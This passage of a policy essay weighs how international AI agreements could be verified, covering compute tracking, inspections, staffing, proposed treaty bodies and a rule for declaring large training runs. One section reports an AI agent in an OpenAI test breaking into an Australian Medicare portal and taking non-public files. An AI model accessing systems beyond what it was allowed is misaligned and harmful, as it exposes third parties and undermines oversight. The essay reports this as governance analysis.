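This objection is strong against a treaty that requires safe behaviour, but weaker against one that limits chips or large training runs. A neutron reading did not reveal what the Soviet Union intended to do with a missile either, but it was enough because the treaty banned a physical object. Compute is also physical, since chips take up space and use electricity. But limiting it is a crude way to control risk because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

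The evidence therefore favours a narrow mandate covering chips, data centres and large training runs. It offers less guidance on membership. Nvidia could add security features to most of the world's new AI chips without a large treaty, but China would have reason to distrust an American company's design, so a wider group of states might need to examine it.

Some monitoring could start without a treaty. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She rated a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rated the feasibility of voluntary company reports as medium and that of compulsory hardware inventories as low. The low rating reflects the lack of a body that could demand inventories, not any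 special difficulty in counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also recommends monitoring publications, along with interviews, to check limits on research itself, although researchers who wanted to hide their work could stop publishing.

### What an inspection could give away

To verify how a company had used its chips, inspectors might need to test its model weights, training data and code. These are the company's most valuable secrets, and foreign intelligence services would want them too. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas American inspectors could not acquire a Soviet missile by looking at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a limit of comparisons with existing treaties.

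The number and location of a company's chips are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this information could have helped an attacker.

For the more sensitive checks, they suggest technology that works rather like an information barrier. Both sides would examine a test program in advance, and the program would then run on the encrypted model inside secure hardware that releases only an agreed result. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits. A thousand pass-or-fail answers would reveal at most a thousand bits, far too few to reconstruct it. But a valuable training method might fit on a page, so an inspector who learned it in an interview could remember it.

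The two sides would also disagree about who could see the test questions. Inspectors would want to keep them secret so that the developer could not prepare the model for them, while the developer would want to check that the questions did not extract its secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues warn that hackers could probably break current versions.

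The risk of theft is a reason to give a verification body a narrow mandate and to let very few people see raw data. An agreement could still have many parties, because they could receive the pass-or-fail results without seeing the models.

### Keeping up with the technology

An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost more than the OPCW's annual budget. Some inspectors would have to understand how an expert might hide a training run, but not all would need to be able to build a frontier model, just as nuclear inspectors don't need to be able to design a bomb.

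Treaties also change slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 protocols still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities develop in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to produce its Model Additional Protocol, which is long enough for 3 to 12 AI cycles.

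Fixed numerical limits would become outdated particularly quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a threshold set at 1 per cent of the world's compute would equal about 0.03 per cent three years later, and many more data centres would exceed it. Raising the threshold would keep the number of inspections manageable, but better chips and algorithms would let developers do more below it. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. It could still give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences.

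New START's commission could revise technical procedures. An AI treaty could similarly let a small committee revise thresholds and testing methods, while the full membership kept control of the basic limits. This is a reason to have few decision-makers and to give them a mandate broad enough to adopt new methods without amending the treaty.

### When companies hold the evidence

Governments built nuclear weapons, but private companies lead AI development and hold most of the records inspectors would need. An incident in Australia in 2026 showed how much outsiders may depend on those companies to report problems.

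On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending in an internal test. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity, but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

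OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. It attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email came 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI spent about a third of that time on the incident after learning of it.

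At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have told the victims much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Dai expects states to need a monitoring organisation in cases like this, where the victim cared about the harm but had not noticed it.

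Self-reporting revealed something that Australian officials had missed, so a verification body should encourage it. But even if OpenAI's reports were all correct, officials could not tell from them whether the company had disclosed everything. On 16 September OpenAI published six incident reports under a new disclosure policy. Tom's Hardware noted that they left out the Australian case, because the policy allows a slower process when an incident affects a third party.

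Governments may want to delay disclosure too. Two days later, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. So a rule requiring companies to notify the affected government would not guarantee that other governments found out.

Checking a company's records independently would be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A year at that rate would cost over $180 million, twice the OPCW's annual budget, so inspectors would probably have to check samples of the company's own review. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud providers, so inspectors could also compare a company's records with those of its providers.

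OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. This is a reason to give an incident-reporting body a wide membership and a mandate to demand records directly from companies. Euratom has comparable powers, but the United States and China have no common legal system to support such powers.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to Hatz, critics of the analogy mainly object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, is developed by private companies, and changes quickly and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about its dangers.

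Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show which policies would fail. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might object for the same reason to an AI agreement that preserved an American lead, whatever inspections it contained.

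Her defence is persuasive for lessons about bargaining, but it doesn't show that nuclear inspection methods would work for AI. Her review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it can't show how many researchers considered the comparison and rejected it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a more hopeful judgement from Baker's 2023 study that, with suitable preparations, verification could be about as manageable for AI as it was in nuclear arms control. This is plausible for large data centres, but much of the preparation is unfinished. Smaller models and their uses are probably more like biological weapons, where states still have no agreed way to verify compliance. In both fields, a dangerous project can be small and use the same equipment as a peaceful one.

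## Proposed bodies for verifying AI agreements

Inspectors could probably check a large data centre, but by early December 2026 no international body had the right to enter one. Governments and companies had set up a dialogue, a scientific panel and a voluntary accord. Researchers and politicians have proposed stronger arrangements, from a two-state commission to a global agency.

### What exists so far

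At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. They had already held a first round of talks (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Their announcements of the deal were nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

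The November meetings settled little of this. Before they began, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's foreign ministry said both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no military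 limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Trump also said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but did not describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Monitoring would be hard because an outsider could not easily tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

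The incident channel is more practical, though specialists interviewed by VOA had modest hopes for it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Medicare breach shows why company reporting matters, since governments can't share incidents that companies haven't reported to them. The US–Soviet commission of 1972 had no inspectors either, but each side could bring evidence from its own satellites, which would rarely detect an AI agent misbehaving inside a company's computers.

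In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates to the Independent International Scientific Panel. They serve in their personal capacity for three years and report annually on AI's opportunities and risks. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel can assess evidence but has no power to inspect a company or judge whether a state has kept a promise.

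Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a more political design in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They proposed that a council of 40 member states approve the annual report, with the power to change its wording by a two-thirds majority, which they thought would encourage governments to accept the findings. But 27 governments could then have rewritten a sentence that the scientists considered correct. The Assembly gave the 40 seats to individuals instead, which protects the science better but gives governments less reason to defend it. The experts' nationality still matters to some governments; Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia.

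Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that January date. An auditor may well find problems that a company's own staff missed, but the company hires the auditor, and other governments are not involved.

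Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators could learn far more than the Americans who watched the gate at Votkinsk, but unlike those Americans they would have no treaty right to be there, so a company could withdraw their access. In a November essay Amodei included independent evaluators among his principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). A law could make it harder for companies to withdraw access, but only in the country that passed it.

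### Two states, or a coalition

The smallest proposal is for the United States and China to check each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how they might do this. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their first step is to find the chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to confirm that none were removed. This requires no new technology, but the inspectors would need access to the data centres.

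Later, chips might report their own locations. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret signing key, because another computer could then answer for it. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

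MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in 2025 for a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. It would verify the limit on training runs by tracking chips and checking their use. This is much more demanding than a commission that exchanges information, but the central bargain would still be between those two states.

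Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. It would keep humans in control of AI, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage risks, and spread AI's benefits. One person familiar with the government's discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. Some British officials imagine starting with technical standards that companies would largely police themselves, then moving to a formal agreement. The formal agreement would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

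The timetable is awkward because Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. The first stage also adds little verification, since companies would check their own compliance. King Charles III launched a separate set of principles with industry backing on 4 December, but they are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

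### Agencies with a wider membership

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain level of capability or compute, with smaller projects exempt. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) also draws on precedents for governing global risks, including nuclear weapons and infectious disease. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü headed the OPCW when its parties voted to let its staff identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria.

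The IAEA does most of its checking in states without nuclear weapons, but the authority that OpenAI's leaders described would have to inspect the states with the most advanced AI from the beginning. Otherwise, it would miss most of the projects it was created to check.

Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies. It would check whether a government had adequate rules for civilian AI and enforced them. States could then refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips. This resembles civil aviation, where an international body audits national regulators rather than inspecting every aircraft.

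Certification would need fewer inspectors and would keep company secrets inside the country, and no Security Council veto could block its trade penalty. But a government might enforce its rules strictly against small companies and overlook violations by its most important one. The trade penalty would also be hardest to use against the leading AI countries, where it would matter most. If the United States failed its assessment, other countries would have to turn away products made with American AI and perhaps do without American chips, which few could manage. Military AI would need a separate agreement.

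Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for a new AI treaty organisation and against giving the job to the IAEA. Its first layer would be a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer. The second would be on-site inspection. The third would be an automatic trigger that starts a challenge inspection when the data show a sufficiently unusual pattern, so that no state has to accuse another. They would model the organisation on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry, and the monitoring network on the test-ban system.

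The argument for the trigger is that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. The chemical weapons record can't confirm this, because suspects without patrons have not faced such requests either, but it supports the broader case for starting some inspections without an accuser.

An open letter of October 2026 proposed the narrowest international mandate. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body to set containment standards for AI with advanced cyber skills and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Developers would initially keep such models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight, and the register would eventually become public. Unless the body could also examine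 companies' logs, the register would depend on companies noticing and reporting incidents.

| Proposal | Members | What it would check | What would start a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China arrangement | 2 states | Location of chips, large training runs | Routine visits or a request by the other side |
| MIRI team's coalition | United States, China and states that join them | Size of training runs, dangerous research | Continuous tracking of chips |
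| OpenAI leaders' authority | An international membership | The most capable systems and their security | Crossing a threshold |
| Jurisdictional certification | States that want certification | National rules and their enforcement | Periodic assessment |
| Uppsala team's organisation | Parties to a multilateral treaty | Compute | Anomalies, requests and routine visits |
| Scientists' proposed body | An international membership | Containment and security incidents | Incident reports and independent oversight |

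Most of these proposals are vaguest about the governing body. Somebody has to choose each threshold or trigger, even if it may look purely technical, and decide what happens when a state disputes the result. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating the triggers and arranging access are still to be worked out.

### Objections from Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. American diplomats similarly objected to the UN's scientific panel, calling it an "overreach" of the organisation's mandate. That panel only writes reports, so they would presumably object more strongly to an agency with inspectors. Trump's promise of guardrails with Xi suggests that he minds a deal between two leaders less than a body in which many countries vote. That favours a two-state commission, but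 a different president might take another view, and a treaty would have to outlast both presidencies.

Bessent gave another reason for caution when he told CNBC that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as AsiaOne reported. A rule that only required declarations would not limit training, but it could reveal how far ahead a company was, and a rival might respond by working faster. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He also thinks the results of the September summit may already be near the most that the relationship can bear.

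The United States might also manage without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart concede that strong export controls and very good protection of model weights might preserve the American lead, and American law alone could then govern the most advanced development for a while. This argument depends on how long the lead would last. If open Chinese models trail the best closed models by only a few months, American law would soon cover too little of the development that matters. If the gap widened to several years, the case for an international inspectorate would be weaker.

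China's stated position is friendlier to the UN. At the General Assembly, China asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop AI) as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for frameworks that guarantee those countries fair inclusion. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

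These statements don't commit China to admitting foreign inspectors, but they do suggest that China would attack a coalition of rich countries as unfair, while the United States would attack a UN agency as an infringement of its sovereignty. One answer is for two states or a small coalition to do the inspecting while the UN panel explains the science to everyone else. This would give developing countries information but no say in the rules. If the rules also restricted who could buy chips, many of them would see the arrangement as another nuclear export club.

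The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, raised a different objection in October, saying that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report. The Act gives the EU considerable power over companies that want to sell there, but much less over a model that a company develops in secret elsewhere and never puts on the European market.

### A rule on declaring large training runs

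The same rule would work differently in each kind of body. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that mentions requiring developers to register large training runs. An agreement might, for example, require developers to declare in advance any run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A run at the threshold therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, such as 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A data centre with 5,000 chips would need 19 months, but ten such centres working together could finish in two months.

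Ruling out undeclared runs by adding up declared chip use would be demanding across a whole country. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's roughly 17 million H100-equivalent chips, its chips provide about 1.15 billion chip-days every three months. One run at the threshold would use 0.25 per cent of that, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.75 per cent of American chip time to rule it out. For China, with 15 per cent of the world's chips, the figure would be nearly 99 per cent.

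Inspectors could make this easier by excluding chips that can't take part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model produces but not the much larger flow of data that training across groups requires. One group working alone would need about 62 years to complete a run at the threshold. If 95 per cent of American chips were in such groups, inspectors would have to account for about 95 per cent of the remaining chips' time, which is more realistic. But they would also have to check that nobody had secretly added a faster connection.

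The three bodies could divide the work like this:

| | Two-state commission | Ten-state coalition | Universal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Companies tell their own government, which tells the other | Companies tell their government, which tells a joint secretariat | Companies tell their government, which tells the agency |
| Who inspects | Officials of the other state | A joint inspectorate | The agency's staff |
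| Who sees the raw data | Both governments | The inspectorate; members see results | A few agency staff; the board sees specific findings |
| Who decides on a disputed site | Both states must agree | Five of the eight members not directly involved | A 35-seat board, unless an automatic trigger applies |

Suppose satellite images show cooling equipment for about 30,000 chips at an undeclared site. The host government says a company uses the building only to run finished models. If the company is instead training a new one, it could finish in a little over three months. With 100,000 chips, it would need 29 days. Inspectors who arrived later might still prove a violation from the logs, but somebody could already have copied the new model elsewhere.

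In the two-state commission, the United States could raise the matter with China as soon as it had the images. If China had made a mistake, it could correct the declaration or invite American officials to look. If China refused, nobody could overrule it, but the United States could retaliate by withholding its own declarations, as it did with its data under New START.

The commission would also have trouble if the site were in a third country. The two governments could require their companies to declare runs wherever they took place, but they could not visit a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent. Chinese customers rent computing power in overseas data centres, and in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips there, according to AsiaOne. Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. Enforcing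 this would keep future American chips under one government and make a small agreement easier to verify, but it would not affect Chinese or other foreign-owned centres.

A coalition could cover some of those countries, but its value would depend on which ten joined. According to Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, any ten countries other than the United States and China would have at most a tenth of the world's capacity. Adding the United States would raise the maximum to about 85 per cent, but the most worrying sites would still be in China.

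If both great powers belonged, the coalition would have two advantages. Its inspectorate could add up the chip time at sites in different countries, and so detect a training run that a developer had split between five members. The accused state would also have no vote on whether to inspect its own site. But China might be in a group with the United States and eight of its allies, all of which could vote to inspect a Chinese laboratory. If China were sure of losing every vote, it would have little reason to treat the inspectors as impartial. It would probably insist on a veto before joining, and the coalition would then have the commission's main weakness.

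The universal agency could send inspectors to Malaysia as well as to China and the United States, provided that all three had joined. It could also start an inspection without an accusation from a state. If its network monitored 1,000 data centres, took one reading a week from each, and wrongly raised an alarm for one reading in a thousand, it would produce about 52 false alarms a year. If there were two real violations that year and the network had an 80 per cent chance of detecting each, fewer than one alarm in thirty would be correct. The agency could ask for an explanation first and send inspectors only if the answer was unsatisfactory. A false alarm would cause less offence because no state would have made an accusation, but developers would soon learn which patterns to avoid.

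A disputed alarm would still have to go to the board. If the board needed a two-thirds majority of all 35 members, 12 could block an inspection by abstaining. Countries that bought their chips from the accused state, or rented its data centres, would have a reason to abstain. Adopting the chemical weapons rule for challenge inspections would remove this obstacle. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, and without them the agency could inspect only about a tenth of the world's capacity. Even if they joined and the board approved the visit, the host could refuse to admit the inspectors, as North Korea did in 1993.
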